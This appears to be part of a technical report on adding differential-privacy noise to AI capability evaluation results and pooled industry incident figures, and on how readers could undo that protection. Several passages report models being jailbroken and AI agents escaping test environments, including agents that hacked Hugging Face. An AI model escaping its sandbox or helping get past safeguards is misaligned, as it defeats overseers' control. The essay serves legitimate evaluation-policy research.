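| 1 | 28 | 9.0 points | 29% | 31% |

Dependence thus reduces both privacy and accuracy. Even a correlation of 0.2 removes nearly two-thirds of the information in the test. The last two columns get closer together further down the table, so the noise reduces the regulator's accuracy least when the copies are perfect, but only because the exact score was already unreliable. An evaluator with the resources for 280 questions would get better privacy and accuracy by writing 280 different ones.

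### Setting the noise when the dependence is known

If the evaluator can describe how the results depend on one another, it can often add less noise than group privacy requires. The Wasserstein mechanism, which provides Pufferfish privacy, does this for a single release, but Pufferfish guarantees can fail when there are several releases.

Bai and colleagues give a second example of this failure, where the guarantee covers each individual record. In a version adapted to evaluations, there are three questions, and the adversary regards each result as a coin toss. For each release, the evaluator tosses a coin. On heads, it publishes whether the results of questions 2 and 3 each match that of question 1. On tails, it publishes whether the number of solved questions is odd or even. Either statement alone leaves the odds on every question exactly even, so the measured privacy loss is zero. But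 if one release shows that both results match question 1 and another shows that the number solved is odd, the adversary can infer that the model solved all three. On average, the adversary needs three releases to see both kinds of statement and work out every result.

To prevent this, Bai and colleagues adjust ε in ordinary differential privacy to allow for the dependence. Their example is an infectious disease. If one person falls ill, close family members are very likely to catch it, friends are less likely to, and acquaintances less likely still. The curator draws a circle around the most affected people and limits the influence on everyone outside it. Widening the circle leaves less influence outside but takes in more people.

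Suppose the circle contains b records, including the secret one, and changing the secret can alter the probability of any pattern of results outside the circle by at most a factor of e^a. If each record has a guarantee of ε, the odds on the secret can grow by at most a factor of

e^(a + bε)

The term bε accounts for the records inside the circle, as in group privacy, and a accounts for everything outside it. The curator can try circles of different sizes and use whichever needs the least noise. The guarantee still holds if the curator uses an upper bound for a, but a loose bound adds more noise than necessary.

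For a family of ten questions, suppose that learning one result changes the probability of any pattern in the other 270 by at most a factor of 1.2. Then a is 0.18. To keep the total at 1, the evaluator sets ε for each question at 0.082, which gives noise with a scale of about 12. Treating all 280 questions as one group would require a scale of 280.

The same calculation shows why a shared skill is harder to handle. If a skill affects questions across the whole test, and each result matches the skill 90% of the time, learning one result can change the probability of a pattern elsewhere by a factor of up to 9. This makes *a* about 2.2, which exceeds the intended total of 1. The evaluator would have to widen the circle until it included almost every question that depends on the skill.

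Ghosh and Kleinberg offer another approach for weak dependence. They define the influence of one record on another as half the logarithm of the greatest factor by which changing the first can alter the probability that the second takes a given value, with all other records fixed. If the influences on each record add up to no more than 1 − δ, then ν is at most 2ε/δ, where δ is unrelated to the δ in (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For example, if the influences on each record add up to at most 0.5, an evaluator can keep ν at or below 1 by setting ε = 0.25, whatever the exact pattern of dependence.

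This is a modest amount of noise, but the condition is strict. If a question is influenced equally by nine others, the condition lets a change in any one of them alter its probability by at most about 12%. The limit falls to about 0.4% if the influence comes equally from all 279 others. Perfect copies fail the condition. Ghosh and Kleinberg warn that near the edge of the condition, a small change in ε or in the strength of the dependence can change ν enormously.

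### Correlations in real data

Worst-case formulas may exaggerate how much correlated records leak in practice. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues, 2025) used four real datasets to measure how much the noisy version of one attribute reveals about another attribute of the same person under the local model, in which contributors add the noise themselves.

At ε = 1, most of these leakages were close to zero, out of a possible maximum of 1. Splitting the privacy budget equally among correlated attributes, as some methods do, would therefore often add unnecessary noise. Leakage also tended to level off as ε grew. In a dataset of celebrity photographs, the noisy record of whether someone wore a necklace never leaked more than about 2.4 about their gender, however little noise was added. The ten imperfect copies above have a similar ceiling, because someone who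 knows the skill for certain still has some doubt about each result.

Leakage can also be larger in one direction than the other. In data on heart patients at ε = 1, a noisy record of heart disease leaked 0.34 about cholesterol level, while a noisy record of cholesterol level leaked 0.18 about heart disease. The same probably happens with tests of skill, because a model that solves a very hard task almost certainly has the easier skills the task requires, but solving an easy task is little evidence that it can solve the hard one.

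Ordinary measures of correlation do not reliably predict leakage. Jayawardana and colleagues explain that these measures describe averages, whereas privacy guarantees cover the worst case. Suppose half of all models have a dangerous skill. Models with the skill solve a certain task 5% of the time, and models without it solve the task 0.05% of the time. The correlation between having the skill and solving the task is only about 0.16. But a single success multiplies the odds that the model has the skill by 100, so with very little noise the leakage approaches ln 100, or about 4.6.

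*Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, December 2025) derives how much Laplace noise, added to a total of several users' reports, would hide a change in one user's value, the user's departure, or their replacement by someone whose data follow a different distribution. It assumes that the reports are independent, an assumption that near-copies among test items break. Under that assumption, the conditions on the noise depend only on the statistics of the user concerned. If the same were true of test items, an evaluator could protect question 47 without modelling the other 279.

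### Could anyone specify the dependence in advance?

An evaluator can know about the dependence it built into the test, such as which questions are versions of one another, which runs repeat the same task, which checkpoints come from the same model, and which steps of a cyber range must come first. It can decide to treat each of these groups as one record before seeing any results. This requires more noise, but the protection doesn't rely on guessing how strongly the results within a group are related.

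Results can also depend on one another because questions draw on the same abilities. Nobody designed this dependence, and it is hard to estimate from earlier models. A set of 280 questions has 39,060 pairs, and a correlation estimated from 30 models, roughly the number the UK AI Security Institute has tested, has a standard error of about 0.18. The rare combinations of results that can cause the greatest leakage may not appear in so few models.

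Even a perfect description of earlier models might not fit the next one. A new training method could improve abilities together that used to develop separately, or improve one without the others. Evaluators test new models partly because they cannot predict which abilities will appear together.

The evaluator cannot safely choose the noise level after seeing the new model's results. If it added more noise whenever the results clustered, the announced noise level would reveal that the model had a broad ability. Pufferfish instead lets the evaluator allow for many possible patterns of dependence, but each added pattern can require more noise. Allowing for every pattern brings the noise back to 141 percentage points.

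It seems reasonable to promise protection for families that the evaluator can identify, but not for abilities that cut across them, because hiding an ability that determines most of the results would also hide the score.

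## What can an adversary with outside knowledge still work out?

Part of the guarantee, the limit of e^ε on the effect of one result, holds however much the adversary knows. The definition of differential privacy in *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2013) does not refer to the adversary, so the limit applies even to one who knows the other 279 results or who trained the model, and nothing the adversary learns later can weaken it.

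An evaluator usually wants to keep readers from learning a particular fact, but readers may be able to learn it from sources other than the published results. Privacy researchers call what an adversary knows from such sources "auxiliary knowledge". If an adversary is already 99% sure that a model can do a task, adding noise to the published score protects very little.

### Asking the model

Anyone with access to a released model can test it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for Beam and several rival models on WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous chemical knowledge. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, Kimi K3 scored 77% and Beam scored 62.4%. If the developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had published only noisy scores for this test, readers could have found more exact scores in a competitor's report.

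Some outsiders do this systematically. In June 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard with all its scores for AI models. It covers nine companies' models on more than a dozen measures, including the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio runs every model in the same configuration so that the scores are comparable.

An adversary doesn't need the evaluator's own questions to estimate a model's ability. Suppose the evaluator publishes a score from 280 questions at ε = 0.1, and the model's true score is 65%. Sampling error and noise together give the published score an error of about 5.8 points. Someone who writes 68 questions of similar difficulty and puts them to the model gets an equally good estimate, because

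√(0.65 × 0.35 / 68) = 0.058

At ε = 1, an adversary would need to ask about 270 questions to match the published score. Someone with one harmful project in mind needs far fewer, since they can ask for the help they want and see whether it is useful.

Refusals make direct testing harder. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a 2025 paper, estimated what models could do before their developers added safeguards, without access to those versions. It used the released models' answers to the WMDP-Chem questions, which are harmless enough that the models almost never refused. The scores are a lower bound on what each model could do without safeguards.

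Some later models refuse much more. SecureBio reports that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. If a model could answer 80% of 280 questions but refuses 35% of them at random, a tester who counts refusals as failures will record 52%. The tester can instead score only the answered questions, but the refused ones are probably the most hazardous, and a 90% refusal rate would leave only 28 questions and a sampling error of 7.6 points.

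Skilled attackers can often get past refusals. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Refusals are even easier to get past in models with openly available weights, because users can cheaply remove the training that causes them. The institute put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so if a developer hides what its closed model can do without safeguards, people may soon be able to test the same capability on an open model.

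Adding noise to a capability score can therefore hide information from a determined reader only if the model is unreleased, the evaluator tested it with safeguards off, or the questions are private. Even then, it doesn't hide everything. Outside testers sometimes get early access to unreleased models, as SecureBio did with two checkpoints of one model. A private test set hides whether the model solved a particular question, but not whether it is good at that kind of problem.

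### Predicting the score from other scores

Someone who can't query a model may still be able to predict its dangerous-capability score from its other benchmark results. Developers often publish results in mathematics, coding and general science, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores were available, so they wrote a program, BenchPress, to predict the rest. It first converts each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. It then looks for two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark that reproduce the known scores as closely as possible when multiplied together and added:

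predicted score = (first model number × first benchmark number) + (second model number × second benchmark number)

Converting the result back to a percentage gives an estimate of the missing score. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. They also treated each of 27 models as newly released and predicted its remaining scores using only five of its own scores and older models' results. The median error was 4.83 points.

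Laplace noise has a median size of 0.69 times its scale, so noise on a 280-question score would need a scale of about 20 questions, or ε = 0.05, to match the typical error of those predictions for new models. At any larger ε, the noise would typically be smaller than a reader's error in predicting the score without seeing it.

That comparison assumes that scores on tests of hazardous capabilities are as predictable as scores on general ones, and the evidence for this is less direct. *Safetywashing* (2024) found strong correlations between WMDP scores and general capability, but the models it tested are now old. More recent work mostly covers general benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looked for common factors behind frontier models' scores in a study of economic benchmarks.

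A model's behaviour is much harder to predict from its general ability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures whether models acting as agents tend to make harmful choices, rather than whether they are capable of harm. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a public test of difficult science questions, with how well their safeguards resisted attacks.

| Source | What it compares | Result |
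|---|---|---|
| *Safetywashing* | General capability and WMDP biology | Correlation of 0.875 |
| *Safetywashing* | General capability and WMDP chemistry | Correlation of 0.811 |
| *Safetywashing* | General capability and WMDP cybersecurity | Correlation of 0.860 |
| Epoch AI | Pairs of general benchmarks | Median rank correlation of 0.73 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier models' scores on several benchmarks | One factor explains 79.4% of the variance |
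| *PropensityBench* | General capability and safe behaviour | Correlation of 0.10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | GPQA score and resistance to attacks | R² of 0.097, a correlation of about 0.3 in size |

(*Safetywashing* prints its three correlations as negative because it counts a high WMDP score as a bad result.)

If we treat the WMDP figures as ordinary linear correlations, a prediction of a model's score from its general capability has an error of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the scores, where r is the correlation. If that standard deviation is 15 points, the error is 7 to 9 points. With an error of 7.5 points, a reader who predicts a score of 75% can be about 98% sure that the model is above a 60% threshold, while a reader who predicts 65% can be only about 75% sure.

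The reader can also combine the prediction with the noisy published score, which has an error of 5.8 points at ε = 0.1. If their errors are independent, a weighted average of the two has an error of about 4.6 points.

Predictions will probably be less accurate for the models that evaluators worry about most. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 methods of predicting a full benchmark score from a subset of its questions. The methods were much less accurate for models stronger than those used to fit them. Epoch AI warns that its correlations are higher when the models span many years, because a 2019 model scores lower than a 2025 model on almost any test. Models released within a few months of one another may rank quite differently from test to test. An average correlation is also little help in predicting the scores of a model that a developer has deliberately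 trained, or avoided training, in biology.

Refusals interfere less with predicting a model's dangerous capabilities from its general scores than with testing them directly. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones in the same family on its biology index because they refuse risky tasks. These models would have no such reason to refuse a mathematics problem, so their general scores may be a better guide to their underlying biology ability than their answers to biology questions.

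The weak correlations at the bottom of the table may matter more than the strong ones at the top when an evaluator decides what to protect. Readers can roughly predict how much a leading model knows about hazardous subjects, but not how easily its safeguards will fail. A result about safeguards therefore gives an attacker more new information, so the evaluator has more reason to withhold it or publish it less precisely.

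### Totals that someone else has published

Exact figures published elsewhere can also help a reader remove the noise. In the small table of chemistry and biology counts, exact row and column totals halved the error. In an example from He and colleagues, the error can shrink almost to zero.

Suppose an institute gives a model a new batch of 20 cyber tasks every week for 64 weeks. It publishes the number solved each week with Laplace noise at ε = 1. Each result affects only one weekly count, so the whole series also has ε = 1. The developer has seen the true results and published exact two-week totals for weeks 1 and 2, weeks 2 and 3, and so on. These give 63 equations for 64 unknown counts, so the totals alone are generally not enough to work out the counts. But a reader who knew any one weekly count could work out all the others by subtraction.

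Each noisy count therefore gives a separate estimate of week 1. Say the true counts for the first three weeks are 12, 15 and 11, so the rolling totals are 27 and 26, and the institute publishes 13.1, 14.6 and 9.9. The reader can estimate week 1 in three ways:

- from its own noisy count: 13.1
- from week 2: 27 − 14.6 = 12.4
- from week 3: 27 − 26 + 9.9 = 10.9

The average is 12.1, which rounds to the right answer. Each estimate has a variance of 2/ε², and their errors are independent, so the average of k estimates has a variance of 2/(kε²). With ε = 1 and all 64 weeks, the standard deviation is

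√(2/64) = 0.18

The table shows how quickly the protection disappears as the chain gets longer.

| Weeks linked by exact totals | Standard deviation of the error | Chance that rounding gives the true count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.71 | 55% |
| 16 | 0.35 | 85% |
| 64 | 0.18 | 99.5% |

Because the totals tie the counts together, a reader who gets week 1 right gets all 64 weeks right.

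The institute added enough noise to protect a single result, but changing only one result would contradict the exact totals. If week 1's count were one higher, week 2's would have to be one lower, week 3's one higher, and so on to week 64. Any two series that fit all the totals therefore differ in at least 64 results, and across 64 results the guarantee weakens to ε = 64.

Xi He and colleagues designed Blowfish, a relative of Pufferfish, to allow for this. The publisher writes a policy that lists the secrets and the exact facts that readers may already know. Two datasets can be neighbours only if both fit those facts. In this example, neighbours' counts differ by one in every week, so adding separate noise to each count would require a scale of 64, which is far too large for a batch of 20 tasks.

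The institute can instead publish a noisy count for week 1 only, using noise with a scale of 1, and calculate the other 63 counts from the rolling totals. Every count then has an error of 1.41 tasks, as the institute originally intended, and readers can't reduce that error by averaging.

This works only if the institute knows about the totals. If the developer publishes them a month after the institute publishes its 64 noisy counts, the institute can't take the counts back. The exact facts may also be private, as when a company subtracts its own results from an industry total. Blowfish covers only facts that hold exactly, because He and colleagues thought publishers could specify these more easily than probable relationships. It doesn't cover knowledge such as "a model this good at chemistry usually does well in biology."

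### Unnamed models with known release dates

An evaluator can also leave out the models' names, as the UK AI Security Institute did in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (18 December 2025) gives transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing the report. Before the report, the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

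The institute said it wanted to show trends across the more than 30 systems it had tested, not to compare specific models or developers. It labelled no models or companies in its own results, and it withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It did not say it had added noise.

But many of the charts plot scores against each model's release date, and release dates are public. Epoch AI, for example, lists OpenAI's o3 under 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 under 7 August 2025. If the thirty release dates were scattered at random over the three years and a reader could read the chart to within three days, about 85% of the points would have no other tested model released within three days of them. Matching real models would be harder, because companies often release models close together and the reader doesn't know which ones the institute tested. Some charts narrow the choice by distinguishing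 reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, from other models.

The clues vary from chart to chart.

| Chart in the Trends Report | Clues to a model's identity | Likely difficulty of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty | Release date, reasoning or not, and later charts with names | Low |
| Biology and chemistry questions | Release date | Moderate |
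| Resistance to attacks, plotted against GPQA score | GPQA scores that developers publish | Moderate |
| Time needed to jailbreak "Model A" and "Model B" | Released six months apart in 2024–2025 | High |

The AI Security Institute itself later published much of the answer for the cyber tasks. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, appears to chart the same beginner and apprentice levels with the models named, starting with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A reader could compare this chart with the earlier one point by point. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, estimates the length of task that named models can complete. According to The Decoder, the chart in the May publication plots older models, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by release date.

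Small remarks can also help an adversary identify an unnamed model. The Trends Report dates the first success on an expert-level cyber task to the second quarter of 2025, and the institute's April 2026 post adds that no model could complete one before April 2025. OpenAI released o3 in the middle of that month, which makes it an obvious candidate but not a certain one, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 later in the same quarter.

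Matching by score is less reliable than matching by date. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from November 2024, gives UK results of 36% on apprentice-level cyber tasks for the upgraded model and 29% for the best of three older models. The Trends Report dates the first average scores above 20% at this level to the fourth quarter of 2024, although all three older models came out before then. The institute had probably changed its tasks or settings between the two reports, so someone looking for a point at exactly 36% could easily choose the wrong one.

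A model's release date could expose a result that an evaluator once chose to withhold. According to the same NIST page, the UK institute was not publishing its biology findings for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet at that time. A year later, the Trends Report charted biology scores by release date for a period that includes the model's release on 22 October 2024. If one of the points belongs to that model, a reader can use the release date to find it and read off the approximate score.

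The jailbreak comparison is probably the most sensitive of these results. It is the hardest to match because the institute gave the time between the two models' releases but not the dates. Among the leading reasoning models that Epoch AI lists between September 2024 and October 2025, at least three pairs came out about six months apart, and the two models in the comparison may not have been leading ones.

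No outsider appears to have published a full list of which model each point in the report represents. There may be little demand for one now that the institute has named models in later posts. Even a correct match could mislead readers about the public model, because the institute sometimes tested versions with different safeguards, and for some older models it tested a later checkpoint than the one first released. Results can differ widely between checkpoints. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that the institute tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

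Noise would have moved the plotted points up or down without changing their dates. A reader who had matched a point to a model would still have learned the model's score on a 280-question test to within about half a percentage point at ε = 1, or about 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, which is enough to tell that a model was far ahead of the experts. Hiding which model a point belongs to would mean protecting the model's whole set of results, which takes 141 percentage points of noise at ε = 1.

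Blurring the dates would have added much less error. If the institute had given only the quarter of each release, the error in each date would have had a standard deviation of about 26 days. For scores that rise by 20 points a year, that is equivalent to an error of 1.4 points in each score. With 30 models spread over 12 quarters, a typical quarter would contain two or three candidates. This protection is modest and has no formal guarantee. A reader could still use the models' public benchmark scores to choose between the candidates, and the protection would fail in any quarter when only one of the tested models came out.

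## Can noise protect single companies in industry-wide figures?

Each point on the AI Security Institute's charts stood for one model, so readers could try to match points to models. An industry body or a government office could instead pool the results of several developers and publish only a total or an average, such as the number of leading companies with a model above a danger threshold. This looks more like the statistics that differential privacy was meant for, with companies in place of people. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so one company's result is much harder to hide than one person's record among millions.

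### A hundred firms and their patches

The closest worked example comes from cybersecurity and uses simulated figures. In *Differential Privacy, Firm-level Data and the Binomial Pathology*, Clark, Garfinkel and Claffy imagine 100 firms that all use the same operating system. Each firm tells a trusted curator what fraction of its machines have the latest security patch, and the curator publishes the average.

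One firm can change the average by at most 0.01, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 0.01. The published average is within 0.03 of the true one 95% of the time (between 0.47 and 0.53 if the true average is 0.5), which is accurate enough to show whether the industry is keeping up with its patches.

The noise also protects a single firm from an attacker who knows the other 99 figures, just as it hid one result in the 100-item test. If those 99 figures average 0.5, the average of all 100 is 0.495 if the last firm patched nothing and 0.505 if it patched everything. A published average of 0.48 makes it more likely that the firm patched nothing, but an attacker who started from even odds would be only 73% sure of that.

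Clark and colleagues doubt that such an attacker is realistic, and say that one who knew all but two of the figures would learn essentially nothing. That seems too optimistic. Suppose each of 100 firms answers yes or no, and the attacker treats the unknown answers as coin tosses. With a noisy count at ε = 1, an attacker who knows 99 answers can guess the last one with 70% accuracy, and an attacker who knows 98 can guess either of the other two with 66% accuracy.

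### When every firm did badly

If the average is 0 instead of 0.5, no firm has patched anything. Publishing the exact average then reveals this about all 100 firms, even to readers who know nothing else about them.

Clark and colleagues call this the "binomial pathology". If each firm patched either all of its machines or none, an average of 0.5 could come from any of about 10^29 sets of 50 patched firms, but an average of 0 or 1 is possible in only one way. Ages in a census block have a similar problem. An average age of 45 reveals little about any one resident, but if the average is 85, most residents are probably over 65, because there are no 130-year-olds to offset much younger residents.

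Noise at ε = 1 hardly helps. If the published average is close to 0, a reader can be fairly confident that the true average is below 0.03. In that case at most three of the 100 firms can have patched everything, and at most six can have patched half of their machines, so few firms could plausibly claim to be the exception.

The privacy guarantee still holds here. As with the smoker's insurance premium, the harm to a firm would have been nearly the same if it had stayed out of the survey. Firms that did stay out are harmed too, because readers will assume they are no better, and an audit proving that a firm wasn't in the data would not restore its reputation. Companies may find this unacceptable, and if the survey is voluntary, a company that expects a bad average, or fears that the average will be used to justify regulation, can refuse to take part.

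An extreme average can be harmful or harmless, depending on what it measures. Firms would be happy to publish a patch rate of 100%. Every developer would also like to announce that no model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, but announcing that all models have crossed it would expose every company.

### Noise only when the result is bad

If the curator adds much more noise to an embarrassing average than to an ordinary one, the extra noise reveals that the average is bad. Any disclosure rule that depends on the result gives the result away like this, including refusing to publish bad averages. Keeping the amount of noise secret doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker who doesn't realise how noisy the figure is may publish a false conclusion about a firm.

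The curator therefore has to choose the noise before looking at the data. Clark and colleagues note that the US Census Bureau used 2010 data to tune its system for the 2020 census. An industry body could tune its noise on results from last year's models, though those may be a poor guide to this year's results.

Leaving out some firms at random doesn't help either. If the curator announces an average from 90 of the 100 firms, a firm can say it may have been one of the ten left out, but a sample of 90 is a very good guide to the other ten.

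### Asking a different question

Clark and colleagues' main advice is to replace the average with a different statistic, such as the number of firms that have patched more than half of their machines. If that number is zero, readers know that every firm is at or below half, but any single firm can still claim to have reached 49%. The curator can also add noise to the counts, so that 90 firms below half and 10 above might appear as 92.5 and 8.7.

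Another version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* by Clark, Garfinkel and claffy, also suggests publishing the median. If the median is 0, readers learn that at least half of the firms did nothing, but they learn nothing about the rest. However, the Laplace mechanism works poorly for medians. If 50 firms patched nothing and 50 patched everything, the median is 0.5, and a change by one firm can move it to 0 or 1. The sensitivity is therefore at least 0.5, or 50 times that of the average.

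The study recommends starting with the harm that a published figure could do to a firm, then choosing the question and the noise to limit that harm, and calculating ε only at the end so that others can judge the protection. This suits companies, whose worries are usually specific, but it gives up the main advantage of differential privacy, which is that the curator doesn't need to foresee what attackers know or want. Clark and colleagues accept that practical judgements of harm can easily go wrong.

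### Four developers instead of a hundred

The noise in an average is inversely proportional to the number of firms. With ten firms at ε = 1, the 95% range is ±0.3, which Clark (2023) calls "essentially useless" in *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*. Raising ε to 10 narrows the range to ±0.03, but an attacker's odds of being right about one firm's figure can then grow by a factor of 22,026.

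Now suppose that four AI developers each report a score between 0 and 1. One developer can move the average by 0.25, so at ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 0.25, and its 95% range is

±0.25 × ln 20 = ±0.75

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.35, so an average of 0.5 could be published as −0.2 or 1.2. If every true average from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a reader who ignored the published figure and always guessed 0.5 would have a typical error of 0.29, smaller than that of a reader who took the figure at face value. By contrast, hiding a single item at ε = 1 added only half a percentage point of noise to a 280-question score.

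Following Clark and colleagues' advice, the four developers could publish a count of how many have crossed a threshold. Two-sided geometric noise, a whole-number version of Laplace noise, suits counts. The probability of adding a particular whole number k is

(1 − a)/(1 + a) × a^|k|, where a = e^(−ε)

At ε = 1, the noise leaves the published count correct 46% of the time, off by one 34% of the time, and off by two or more 20% of the time. An error of one can change "no developer has crossed the threshold" to "one has", or the reverse. A lawmaker who acts on any published count of one or more would act needlessly 27% of the time when the true count is 0, and fail to act 27% of the time when it is 1.

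A larger ε makes the count more accurate but also makes each company's result easier to infer. The last column of the table shows the most a reader can learn about one company's result if they know the other three and start from even odds on the fourth.

| ε | Noise in the average (95% range) | Count is correct | Greatest certainty about the fourth company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1.50 | 24% | 62% |
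| 1 | ±0.75 | 46% | 73% |
| 2 | ±0.37 | 76% | 88% |
| 3 | ±0.25 | 91% | 95% |
| 5 | ±0.15 | 99% | 99.3% |

To publish the correct count 95% of the time, the developers would need ε = ln 39, or about 3.7, and the reader could then become 97.5% sure of the fourth result. Getting the average back to within 0.03 would take ε = 25, which allows the reader's odds to grow by a factor of about 72 billion.

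### A company can subtract its own figure

Four developers might decide that noise would make their average too inaccurate and publish the exact average instead. Readers with no other information may learn little from it, but each developer already knows its own figure.

Suppose the exact average is 0.55, so the four scores add up to 2.2. Company A, which scored 0.9, can subtract its own score and learn that its three rivals' scores total 1.3, or about 0.43 on average. If two of them have published scores of 0.5 and 0.6 in their model reports, Company A can also work out that the last rival scored 0.2.

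Counts have the same problem. If three of four companies are reported to be above a threshold and Company A knows it is below, it can infer that all three rivals are above. If each company independently has an even chance of being above the threshold, the count will be 0 or 4 one time in eight, revealing all four results to an outsider. Each participant, knowing its own result, will learn all of its rivals' results one time in four. With 100 such companies, either kind of disclosure would be extremely unlikely.

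It might be better to ask whether any of the four companies has crossed the threshold. An exact "no" reveals that all four are below it, which they would probably welcome. An exact "yes" raises an outsider's estimate for each company from 50% to only 53%, or to 57% for the other three if the reader is a participant that knows it is below the threshold itself. A "yes" might persuade a legislature that it needs a law, but it wouldn't tell a regulator which company to inspect. This protection depends on the four seeming equally likely to have crossed the threshold beforehand, because if everybody knows which company has the strongest model, a "yes" points to that company.

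### California's yearly incident report

California will soon have to publish pooled information from a small number of AI companies. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovery. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack. The report goes to the Legislature and the governor, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters pointed out that because the report is anonymized, the public won't learn which models were involved.

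These are incidents rather than test scores, but the numbers may be just as small. A National Law Review summary lists the main kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported in September. Other incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also fell outside the reporting law. The law excludes behaviour during safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running, according to KQED. The first yearly report could therefore cover only one or two incidents, or none.

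Cal OES does not appear to have published a method for producing the report. Its web page for the California Cybersecurity Integration Center explains how to report an incident, but not how the office will combine or anonymise what it receives. In August 2026, neither the state's register entry for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* nor Cal OES's list of *Reports to the Legislature* showed a filed report. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how to triage incident information as one of the choices California makes at the start of implementation.

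Removing company names would provide little protection if the report covered only one incident. The company that reported the incident would know that Cal OES had reviewed none from its rivals. Other readers could probably identify the company from a short description, because an incident serious enough to kill or injure someone would very likely have been in the news.

Noise would cause a different problem by adding incidents that never happened. Developers have to report the date of each incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Suppose Cal OES published a 32-cell table that divided a year's incidents by quarter, by four kinds of harm, and by whether they involved internal use. If there were five incidents, each in a different cell, 27 cells would be empty. Geometric noise at ε = 1 would hide whether any one incident had happened,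 but even after Cal OES changed negative counts to zero, about seven of the empty cells would show false incidents. On average, they would show 11 or 12 in total, more than twice the number of real incidents, so Cal OES could hardly publish the table.

Publishing only the total would avoid most of these false incidents, but noise sized to hide one incident would not protect a company that files several. To hide up to five incidents from one company at ε = 1, Cal OES would need five times as much noise, and the published total would be correct only 10% of the time.

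*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a November 2026 announcement from the California governor's office, recommends expanding incident reporting and refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from testing environments. More reported incidents would raise the total but not the number of companies. If 40 incidents were reported, noise that protects each incident at ε = 1 would leave the published total within 3 of the true one 97% of the time. But if four companies had reported ten each, hiding one company's contribution at the same ε would require noise with a 95% range of about ±30.

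### How METR reported on four companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, negotiated with companies over what it could disclose in its industry-level *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), instead of adding noise. The report names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as its four participants. Each gave METR non-public information and access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose.

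The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft as notice one week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR had less independence under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

Any company could have METR redact a non-public fact about it or publish the fact without naming the company. With only four participants, anonymity is weak. An outsider with no other clues has a one-in-four chance of guessing which company an anonymous statement describes, and another participant has a one-in-three chance because it can rule itself out. Omitting names gives no protection when a statement applies to all four companies.

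METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says companies removed some interesting supporting details without the report noting it. Unmarked redactions avoid one of the leaks that Clark and colleagues describe, because readers can't draw conclusions from a gap they can't see. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement about which missing information mattered.

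Participants could also leave at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, without METR telling anyone. This protects a company that dislikes what the evaluator has found, but it can bias the industry-wide figures. Suppose two of four companies have crossed a threshold and one of those two leaves. The published share falls from one-half to one-third, although nothing has changed at any company. Nothing suggests this happened in METR's pilot, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company began the process and withdrew.

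METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the silent-exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. A future organiser could prevent hidden withdrawals by announcing the participants at the start, but then everyone would notice if a company left, and might guess why.

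## Where does differential privacy protect people and test sets in evaluation work?

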